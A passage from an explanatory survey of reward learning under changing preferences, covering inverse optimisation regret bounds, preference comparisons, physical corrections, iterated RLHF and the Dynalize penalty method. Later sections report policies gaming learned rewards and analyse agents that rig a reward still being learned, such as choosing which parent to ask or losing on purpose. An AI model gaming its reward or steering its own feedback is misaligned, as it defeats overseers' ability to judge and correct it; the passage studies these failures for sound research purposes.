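The guarantees concern how well the reward explains the observed moves. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total shortfall in fit over T moves, compared with the best single reward chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than log T. The guarantee for neural networks is weaker. On average, the estimates approach points where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit.

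Both results assume one goal for the whole trip. The algorithm also multiplies the loss at move t by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.99 move 400 counts about 2% as much as the first. A change of goal that late would hardly affect the estimate.

### Keeping several strategies

Faced with people who want different things, engineers can store several rewards instead of averaging them into one. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, do this with a method called FLAIR. It builds on adversarial IRL and splits the reward into a part shared by everyone who does the task and a part for each strategy, meaning each distinct style of doing it. Every strategy also has its own stored policy. When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR works as follows:

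1. Try random mixtures of the stored policies, where a mixture is a weighted average of their actions.
2. Run each mixture and measure how far the states it visits differ from those in the demonstration. If the best mixture is close enough, store only its weights.
3. Otherwise, train a new policy and reward on the demonstration. If the new policy matches the demonstration better than the best mixture does, store it as a new strategy.
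4. Update the shared reward and the strategy rewards.

Averaging the actions of a policy that passes a pond on the left and one that passes it on the right can produce a policy that drives into the water. The comparison in the second step should reveal this, because the averaged policy visits states that the demonstration doesn't contain.

The last step includes a rule to keep the strategy rewards distinct. If a table tennis demonstration has a weight of 25% on the topspin strategy, the update pushes its return under the topspin reward towards 1.39 less than the return of the demonstration that started the strategy, because exp(−1.39) is about 0.25. A demonstration with zero weight on topspin should score as low as possible under that reward.

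With ten demonstrations on each of three simulated control tasks, FLAIR's returns averaged 57% better than the best competing method's. Finding a mixture took 78% fewer practice episodes than training a new policy to the same standard. In a longer test with 100 demonstrations per task, FLAIR stored 17, 10 and 6 strategies, and its performance held steady or improved. However, Chen and colleagues made 95 of those demonstrations by mixing five original policies, which favours a method that looks for mixtures.

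Another experiment used a real robot arm that plays table tennis. One person taught the arm four strokes by moving it by hand, and then 28 people demonstrated the stroke they preferred. They rated FLAIR's best mixture above a policy trained from scratch, both for playing the shot (66.9 against 56.6) and for matching their style (96.6 against 90.0). The participants' styles didn't come from a set of known mixtures, so this is better evidence that a few stored strategies can serve new people.

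In the park, FLAIR could keep one strategy for walkers who avoid grass and another for those who seek it out, and the older strategy would still be available if wet weather made it useful again. But if the first few demonstrators are too similar, both the stored strategies and the shared reward start out biased. Each strategy's reward also keeps changing during adversarial training, so one that worked for an early user can deteriorate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a method with a stable final reward, such as f-IRL, might prevent this, though it would be much slower.

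### What learning a fixed preference can cost

How much true reward could a robot lose in total while it learns what the gardener wants? Online inverse linear optimisation answers this for a simpler problem, in which each decision stands alone. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, introduce it with a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior doctor chooses. In the park, the gardener might choose a route every morning from those that are open. In each round t:

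1. The learner sees the available options, each described by d features.
2. It recommends one of them, x̂ₜ.
3. The gardener chooses the option xₜ with the highest reward w*·x, and the learner sees the choice but never the hidden weights w*.

The regret after T rounds is the true reward lost so far by following the recommendations:

R_T = Σ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ)

A learner can keep regret low without ever finding w*. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) defend regret as the right measure because choices give no evidence about parts of w* that don't affect them. For example, while the fence is up, the gardener's choices give no evidence about the weight on flower beds. Once the fence comes down, the learner may lose some reward before the gardener's choices correct its estimate of that weight.

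The bounds on regret have improved greatly since 2017. The last column shows their scale for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Year | Order of the bound | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | √T | Any options | 1,000 |
| 2021 | d log T | Any options | 138 |
| 2021 | exp(d log d) | Any options | 10 billion |
| 2026 | d log d | Options with an exchange structure | 23 |
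| 2026 | d | Any options, but impractical to compute | 10 |
| September 2026 | d | Any options, fast to compute | 10 |

A bound that grows with T, however slowly, allows the total loss to increase for ever. The bounds in the last four rows don't depend on T, so the total loss stays finite even if the robot runs for ever. Dewasurendra was the first to reach order d, with a method whose computing time per round grows like T to a power proportional to d. Cai and colleagues' algorithm needs only about d² operations and one search for the best option per round. An AI system called Cogentic found this result and its proof from a single prompt, and the researchers verified the proof. With ten features, and with w* and all the options scaled to a length of at most 1, the total loss never exceeds about 208, and one bad recommendation can add up to 2. No method can guarantee less than order √d, which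 leaves a gap between √d and d.

After each mistake, the algorithm moves its estimate of w* in the direction xₜ − x̂ₜ, from its own recommendation towards the gardener's choice. The gardener's choice is at least as good as the recommendation under w*, and no better than it under the estimate, so w* lies at least as far along that direction as the estimate does. The proof needs only that each choice be at least as good as the recommendation, so the gardener doesn't have to choose perfectly.

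The algorithm takes smaller steps in directions where it has already received a lot of feedback. With one feature, the steps of a standard method shrink roughly like 1/t, and their sum grows like log T. Cai and colleagues' steps shrink like 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² never exceeds 1.65, which removes the dependence on T.

The shrinking steps are also why the preference has to stay fixed. Suppose the weight on grass flips from −0.83 to +0.83 after round 1,000, so the estimate has to move by 1.67. If the steps are 1/t², all the remaining steps add up to 0.001. If they are 1/t, the estimate needs at least 4,300 more rounds. Cai and colleagues point out that misleading feedback exposes the same weakness. Once such feedback has pushed the estimate too far, even perfectly honest feedback can't bring it back, and regret then grows in proportion to T.

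Their method tolerates some misleading feedback. Let C be the total amount by which the gardener's choices are worse than the recommendations, measured by w*. The regret is of order d + C, provided the engineers know an upper limit on C when they set the step sizes. If the gardener's preferences change permanently, C could exceed any such limit, because later choices can keep counting as errors under the old w*.

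Oki and Sakaue's method needs no limit on the number of errors. It applies to choices with a simple exchange structure, such as which three of ten flower beds to water each day. If the gardener waters the roses when the tulips could have taken their place, the learner records that roses rank above tulips. It then bases its recommendations on any ranking that fits all its records. If the records form a loop, with roses above tulips, tulips above lilies and lilies above roses, no fixed ranking fits them, and the learner starts again. If the gardener makes C mistaken choices, the regret is of order (C + 1) d log d.

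Oki and Sakaue designed the restart to deal with errors, but it would also help if the gardener's preferences changed. With ten beds, the learner can record at most 45 comparisons without a loop, and in the basic version of their method every wrong recommendation adds at least one comparison. If the gardener changed their ranking once, a learner that restarted at the first loop would make at most 91 wrong recommendations in total, however late the change came.

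### How fast to forget

If preferences keep changing, the step size must not shrink to zero. The simplest solution is to keep it constant, which makes old recordings gradually lose their influence, but then the estimate never settles. The table shows both effects for the grass weight, updated after each crossing. The second column applies when the walkers' average weight jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, and the third when their preferences stay the same.

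| Step size | Crossings until the weight changes sign | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.07 |

With steps of 0.5, a weight of −0.83 turns positive if two walkers in a row happen to cross two patches each. This happens in more than 1% of consecutive pairs even when nobody's taste has changed. With steps of 0.01, such coincidences hardly matter, but after a real change in taste the robot makes about 110 trips by the wrong route and loses more than 180.

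The best step size depends on how often preferences change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses an algorithm with a constant step size μ when the reward jumps at random at a rate η. If η is much smaller than μ, the reward is effectively constant while the algorithm learns it. If the two are similar, the estimate follows the jumps. If η is much larger than μ, the estimate can't follow the jumps and settles on the long-run average of the rewards. For walkers who spend half their time liking grass and half disliking it, the average reward for grass is 0.

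These results describe the limit of very small steps, and an engineer who doesn't know η can't use them to choose μ. Krishnamurthy's observer also has more information than the gardener's recordings provide, because it watches other agents learn and sees noisy measurements of the direction in which each agent's reward increases.

Another approach is to estimate a separate reward for each period and penalise the differences between neighbouring periods. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, does this for people who allocate limited resources, such as hospital beds, and whose priorities θₜ change over time:

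minimise: Σ misfit(θₜ) + λ Σ distance(θₜ, θₜ₋₁)

Setting λ = 0 gives each period an independent estimate, while a very large λ makes all periods share one. Independent estimates can change sharply between periods even when priorities are steady, because people's decisions may depend only weakly on some combinations of priorities. Cha uses σ to measure the weakest such dependence and proves, for a linear model, that the error in θₜ is at most the misfit divided by σ. If σ is 0.05, a misfit of 0.02 can correspond to an error of 0.4.

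The choice of distance in the penalty also affects which kinds of change the estimate can follow. With a squared distance, the penalty is 2.78 for one jump of 1.67 but only 0.28 for the same change spread over ten equal steps, so the estimate tends to spread a sudden change over several periods. With an absolute distance, the penalty is 1.67 in both cases. In Cha's experiments on two simplified allocation problems, the penalty gave a compromise between a fixed estimate that adapted too little and independent estimates that varied too much.

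This calculation needs the whole sequence of decisions, so Cha uses a different algorithm when decisions arrive one at a time. It takes a gradient step after each decision. Compared with priorities that are allowed to move, its total excess misfit is of order

√T (1 + V_T)

where V_T is the total distance the priorities travel. Over 10,000 rounds, one flip of the grass weight gives V_T = 1.67 and a bound of 267, or 0.027 per round if we ignore constants. A hundred flips give about 1.7 per round, which is too large to guarantee much. The bound is therefore useful when priorities drift slowly or change rarely. It also limits only the misfit to observed decisions, whereas Cai and colleagues' bound limits the true reward lost.

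Engineers who expect the reward to change suddenly a few times can look for the reward with the fewest changes, as Shehab and colleagues do. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. When no constant reward can, it records a switch and begins a new interval. With limited data, it accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error.

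They tested this on a grid of 25 squares, in a task of 50 moves during which the true reward switched five times, and averaged the results over ten sets of rewards.

| Recorded trajectories | Switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With little data, the algorithm misses real switches because the margin of error is wide enough for one reward function to cover several true ones. It never found more switches than there were. An engineer who relied on it with too few recordings would therefore keep old preferences too long rather than discard them too soon.

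Letting the reward vary over time also helped when Shehab and colleagues reused learned rewards in new environments. They used their other method, which looks for rewards built from a few features whose weights change over time, and gave it the demonstrator's exact policy. They then made two new versions of the grid, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. In both, policies trained on the time-varying rewards predicted the right behaviour better than policies trained on a single fixed reward, even though the fixed-reward method was given the true features.

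Millions of recordings of the same 50 moves are useful only if the goal switches at the same points in every recording, as it might in a daily routine. If the goal changes just once, as when the walkers take up picnicking, only the recordings made since then show the new goal.

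## Correcting the reward with feedback on the agent's own behaviour

New demonstrations can keep a reward up to date with what people do, but they may contain no evidence about the agent's own mistakes. The robot whose learned reward for crossing the flower bed is 2, when the true reward is −5, drives through the tulips on every trip. The gardener could record another hundred crossings, all on the path, but those recordings alone would provide no basis for revising the estimate for flower beds.

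The alternating loop of IRL does better because it lowers the reward for whatever the robot does more often than the gardener, but it does this whether the difference is a fault or an improvement. If the robot finds a short cut behind the bandstand that the gardener never thought of but would welcome, the loop penalises that too. A gardener who watches the robot can approve the short cut and reject what it does to the flowers.

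Judging may also take less skill than demonstrating. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. This can fail for yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues concede, because checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it. People also don't always want a machine to do what they would do themselves. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations, a preference that more recordings of their driving would not reveal.

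### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgments into a reward with three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment and trains on the current learned reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair. The person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is dropped.
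3. A neural network refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, and the policy continues on the new version.

The third process needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total learned rewards of the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the network's rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two options with equal total rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the totals differ by 1, the option with the higher total has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 6, it has a 99.8% probability. In chess ratings, a difference in points similarly corresponds to a probability of winning.

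Suppose the gardener compares a crossing by the path, with a learned reward of 1, and one through the flowers, with a learned reward of 2. The model predicts a 73% chance that the gardener prefers the flowers, but the gardener picks the path. A gradient step of size 1 then moves each reward by 0.73, which raises the path to 1.73 and lowers the flowers to 1.27. This single comparison makes the path the robot's best route. Learning how bad the flowers are takes much longer, because the true difference is 6 and the estimate would need about 200 comparisons to reach it, with the gardener choosing the path every time.

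People also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice from going above 95%, so one careless click can't force a huge change in the reward.

They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons, and their results varied more. Some matched training on the true reward, but with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. They also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, which would have been hard to demonstrate with that body or to write a reward for.

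### The same number of comparisons, all at the start

To test whether the timing of feedback matters, Christiano and colleagues also fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so there was no human error. The number of comparisons was essentially unchanged, but the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

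Their explanation is that the policy's behaviour keeps changing, so a reward learned from early clips captures only part of the task. This could happen in Pong because a beginner constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that winning is good. An agent trained on this reward would soon stop missing, and then could not increase its reward by learning to win points.

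This experiment is among the cleanest evidence against freezing a reward early, because it changes when people give feedback but not how much they give. Its scope is limited, because the early comparisons came from an untrained policy. Demonstrations would have included at least some good play, which is a reason to begin with them.

Leike and colleagues based their case for online feedback on this test and on the following year's results with frozen Atari rewards. When the reward is learned alongside the agent's behaviour, it gets data from the new situations the agent reaches, and a person can spot an attempt to game the reward and rate it poorly. They also wanted the agent to help decide when to ask for feedback, since constant supervision could be too expensive.

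They acknowledged that such feedback is reactive, because a person can only judge what has already happened. That is tolerable in a simulation, but a cooking robot that uses a poisonous ingredient has done the damage before anyone can give it a low rating. To prevent this, the reward has to be accurate in situations that the agent has never visited. They suggested asking people about hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, because generated video of unfamiliar events could be wrong or incomprehensible.

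### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık and colleagues combined demonstrations with questions in a method called DemPref. It first uses Bayesian IRL on the demonstrations to assign a probability to each candidate set of weights w, then updates these probabilities after every answer, so later answers can outweigh the demonstrations. The robot generates the trajectories for each question itself, so it can ask about things it has never done and may never do.

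A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. DemPref measures this as the expected information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if w were known

In the fenced park, the weight on a flower bed was either 0, with a probability of 94%, or −10, with a probability of 6%, and crossing a patch of grass reduced the reward by 0.83. The robot could ask whether the gardener would rather see it cross one bed or one patch of grass. Someone who didn't care about flowers would still choose the grass 30% of the time, so choosing the grass raises the probability of −10 only to 17%. If the robot asks about one bed or five patches, someone who didn't care would almost never choose the grass, and the same answer raises the probability to 80%. The expected information gain is 0.10 bits for the first question and 0.27 bits for the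 second.

An older selection rule, volume removal, would pick the question about one patch, because its answer is harder to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that even a question with two identical options satisfies this rule, though the robot learns nothing from the answer. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. With information gain, the robot can also stop asking once even the best question would take more of the person's time than its information is worth.

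They proved that under their model, collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but a robot can choose more informative questions once it has learned something about the reward. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. With a robot arm that was hard to steer, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, because poor demonstrations made the robot too confident in the wrong reward.

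Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal, stay low and avoid a block. Each used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations. The researchers trained a new policy on each learned reward and ran it with the objects rearranged, so this was a relearning test of sorts. People judged the robot trained with DemPref significantly better at the task. The IRL rewards often put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer to the robot, the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

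Several participants had struggled to steer the arm, which put IRL at a disadvantage. This study also used the older selection rule. Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, and each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

Actively selecting which clips to ask about doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

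### Pushing the robot

A person standing next to a robot can also correct it by hand. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance, and go back to their planned path once the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as evidence that the reward is wrong. Their robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted, and then updates its weights:

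new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

This update has the same form as the maximum entropy gradient, but it uses the features of a single corrected path instead of the demonstrators' average, and those of the planned path instead of the model's average. The robot then replans the rest of the task. The old weights can come from any source, including demonstrations, although in these experiments the researchers deliberately chose wrong ones.

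Suppose the delivery robot plans to cross two flower beds, and the gardener pushes it onto a route with no beds and one patch of grass. With α = 0.5, the weight on beds falls from 0 to −1, as it should. But the weight on grass also rises from −0.83 to −0.33, only because the new route happened to include some. To limit such accidents, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that changed most, here the flower beds. This rule of thumb would update the weight on grass instead if the new route had crossed three patches.

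In a study with ten people and a real arm carrying a cup, people used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that sprang back. The robot that learned also did the task better. In a second study with 12 people, updating one feature's weight at a time led to a better final reward when two weights were wrong. When only one was wrong, the results were mixed: the robot was less likely to disturb the weight that was already right, but it corrected the wrong one less accurately. Participants in both studies saw the desired path beforehand, so neither study tested what happens when people are unsure what they want.

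*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a related method that infers the reward from a series of pushes. Even several pushes may not show why the person is correcting the robot, because moving its arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest keeping the robot's path fixed and moving the objects instead. If removing the laptop makes the path acceptable, the laptop was the problem.

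The researchers simulated a laptop with a cup beside it, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned this from corrections to the robot. With corrections to the scene, a model given hand-built measurements of where each object lay relative to the gripper learned roughly the right reward, while two more flexible models marked too wide an area as forbidden. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is not yet known how other people would use the method.

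### Four rounds of retraining

Engineers often train language models on comparisons in several rounds, with new judgments of the latest model's answers in each. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether this stops a policy from exploiting its reward or only postpones the problem. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

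The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on example answers. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people and defined the true reward. The learned reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in each pair.
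3. A new reward model trained on the choices.
4. The policy trained on that reward for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions. They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Decision | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to fit | Newest round, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample of all rounds | Pooling was best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest round alone |
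| Which reward to train on | Newest model, average score of all models, lowest score of any model, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling |
| Where the policy starts | Original fine-tuned model, last round's policy, or a blend of the two | The original was the most reliable |

In the first round, the true reward rose, then fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had a positive true reward at that distance, whichever comparisons the reward model had used. The learned reward also came closer to the true one with every round.

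By round four the pooled data contained 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 in round one, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger datasets reduce this kind of exploitation. But the variant that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round with the same amount of data, which supports the claim that judging the policy's latest answers helps in itself.

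For most variants, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four in every design. Part of it didn't show in the averages. When the researchers compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even in the last round. The setting was favourable in one respect, because a single model made all the judgments by a consistent standard, which a team of human reviewers would struggle to do.

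### Penalties for newly observed tricks

A round of retraining leaves the reward frozen until the next one, and a policy can learn a new trick in between. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize, which makes small corrections during training. The reward model itself stays frozen. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that seem to earn a high reward. It can add one penalty to a list, described in a sentence or two. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the policy trains on

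reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

When none of the answers in a step triggers a penalty, the system removes it from the list.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. They learned the reward models from human preferences, which for counselling came from clinical psychologists. To measure real quality, they used separate benchmarks graded by a language model, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

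| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score over steps 150–200 | Learned reward over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone increased the learned reward but made the agent's work worse. Stopping that training when the work was at its best would have avoided the decline but still fallen short of Dynalize. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have biased the results in Dynalize's favour. However, when two other models graded the same counselling conversations, Dynalize's advantage was at least as large.

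The exploits were rather banal. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. With Dynalize, the "Okay" replies became more common in the same way until a penalty covered them, and then declined.

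An alternative is to train the reward model to penalise these tricks. Baldo and colleagues used their list to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a good answer that had none of the listed habits with an answer that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A new policy then exploited the retrained model in mostly different ways, and the benchmark score again rose and then fell. This is discouraging, but they retrained the reward model only once and then froze it for the whole run. The result agrees with what Wolf and colleagues saw after a single round, and it does not show what three or four rounds would have achieved.

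People supplied the original preferences, but Dynalize corrects the reward using a language model's judgment of which habits count as faults. A penalty on lengthy explanations, for example, will suit some patients better than others.

### What the corrections cost and what they miss

Human feedback is cheap for simple tasks. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. But a second or two of a video game is easy to judge. Someone who had to read a whole novel before answering would cost far more and still provide at most one bit of information.

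The delay before a correction can matter more than the effort it takes. If the robot makes 50 trips a day through the flowers and the gardener reviews its clips once a week, it makes 350 bad trips before the first correction, each with a regret of 6. A rare exploit can go unnoticed for longer. Dynalize keeps a proposed penalty only if the bad habit appears in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. Even if the model recognised every instance, a habit found in 1% of answers would pass that test about 4% of the time, and one found in 10% would pass about 84% of the time.

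A very common exploit is also hard to correct with a penalty, because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average of 16 answers to the same prompt. If all 16 use the exploit, they all lose the same 0.5, and the penalty has no effect on what the policy learns. When 99% of answers use the exploit, about 85% of these groups consist entirely of answers that use it. A penalty therefore works best if it is introduced while some answers still don't use the exploit.

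More frequent feedback doesn't help with faults that the reviewer can't see. Short clips of Q*bert were confusing to watch, which may explain the failure in that game. The original rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for using too much force, but force isn't visible on video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, since no viewer could have taught it. A real robot trained without it would wear out its motors. Leike and colleagues list other outcomes that people can't easily judge unaided, such as machine code, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear years later.

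They propose to train assistants for the reviewers, again using learned rewards. For an agent that writes a novel, one assistant might summarise the plot while another checks the grammar. Each assistant's task has to be easier to judge than the task it supports, and the list of tasks has to cover everything that matters, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. It is an open question whether small errors by the assistants would add up to large ones.

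Finally, correcting the reward may not repair a policy that has already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's policy, a policy that had badly exploited its reward in round two still had an average true reward at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then its answers varied much less, so there were few alternatives for the better reward to reinforce. Blending the old policy with its starting point brought steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst cases. Restarting from the original model each round was safer, but it discarded whatever the policy had learned.

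It is better to avoid the bad round in the first place. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward to the first comparisons before the policy began to train, then kept correcting it. This pretraining was meant to keep the policy from learning something from an untrained reward that it could never unlearn.

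## How an agent can influence a reward that is still being learned

When the gardener judges the robot's crossings and engineers refit the reward function to those judgments, the robot's behaviour helps determine its reward function. If the robot can affect the judgments, it could raise its reward by making the gardener easier to please, without driving any better. Amodei and colleagues wanted to remove this danger by fixing the reward function in advance, and refitting brings it back.

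### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent that learns its reward while pursuing it has reason to bias the learning. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to follow, and the answer determines which career the child pursues. Banking is easier, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, compared with only 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child maximises reward by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, but ends up with the reward that is easier to earn.

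In general, a learning process gives each candidate reward R a probability P(R | h), where h is the complete history of what the agent did and observed. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over candidate rewards. The history affects both how well the agent does and which reward measures its success. The agent can therefore increase the total either by performing better or by steering the learning towards a more generous reward.

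Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this steering. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R be the average of the candidate rewards after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from every point the agent might reach,

Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

The agent may then learn different things by acting differently, but it can't shift the average result.

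A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment. Each possible environment μ has fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for the rewards, and the agent's actions can only reveal which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The child's situation can be of either kind, or neither, depending on what the parents might say:

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father does | Learning process |
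|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's beliefs after an observation, averaged over what it might observe, equal its current beliefs. The coin-toss case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certain, while asking the father makes medicine certain. A fixed P(R | μ) would have to give both careers a probability of 1 in this environment, which is impossible.

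The converse is partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards and therefore the same best policies. The new process's rewards can be odd mixtures of the original ones. In the coin-toss case, if both parents would say "banker", the reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

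An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards for a White win and a Black win without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

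Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than another under every candidate reward. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. A child who knows both answers in advance still asks her, because that gives a total of 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would score higher under both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate rewards leads the agent to make one.

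### Refusing to ask

They also trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 if banker is the right career. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 if doctor is the right career. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the money's expected value is 5.

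For the comparison, the mother's answer defines the true reward. A second agent, called the counterfactual agent, uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. Both agents know the probabilities of the parents' answers.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
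| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted, because only the actual answer makes the money worth 10. In the second row, it could predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and takes the money before getting an answer. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and his answer is wrong half the time.

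Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. An agent that maximises the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward. If it instead maximises the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write in the envelope itself. Under the counterfactual method, the agent maximises the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so.

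A pretrained reward is like the envelope from an hour ago. The counterfactual version allows more learning, but the agent must predict what would have happened without it, and someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Most of the ways a gardener might correct a robot are modifications of this kind.

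### Tampering with the reward, the feedback or the camera

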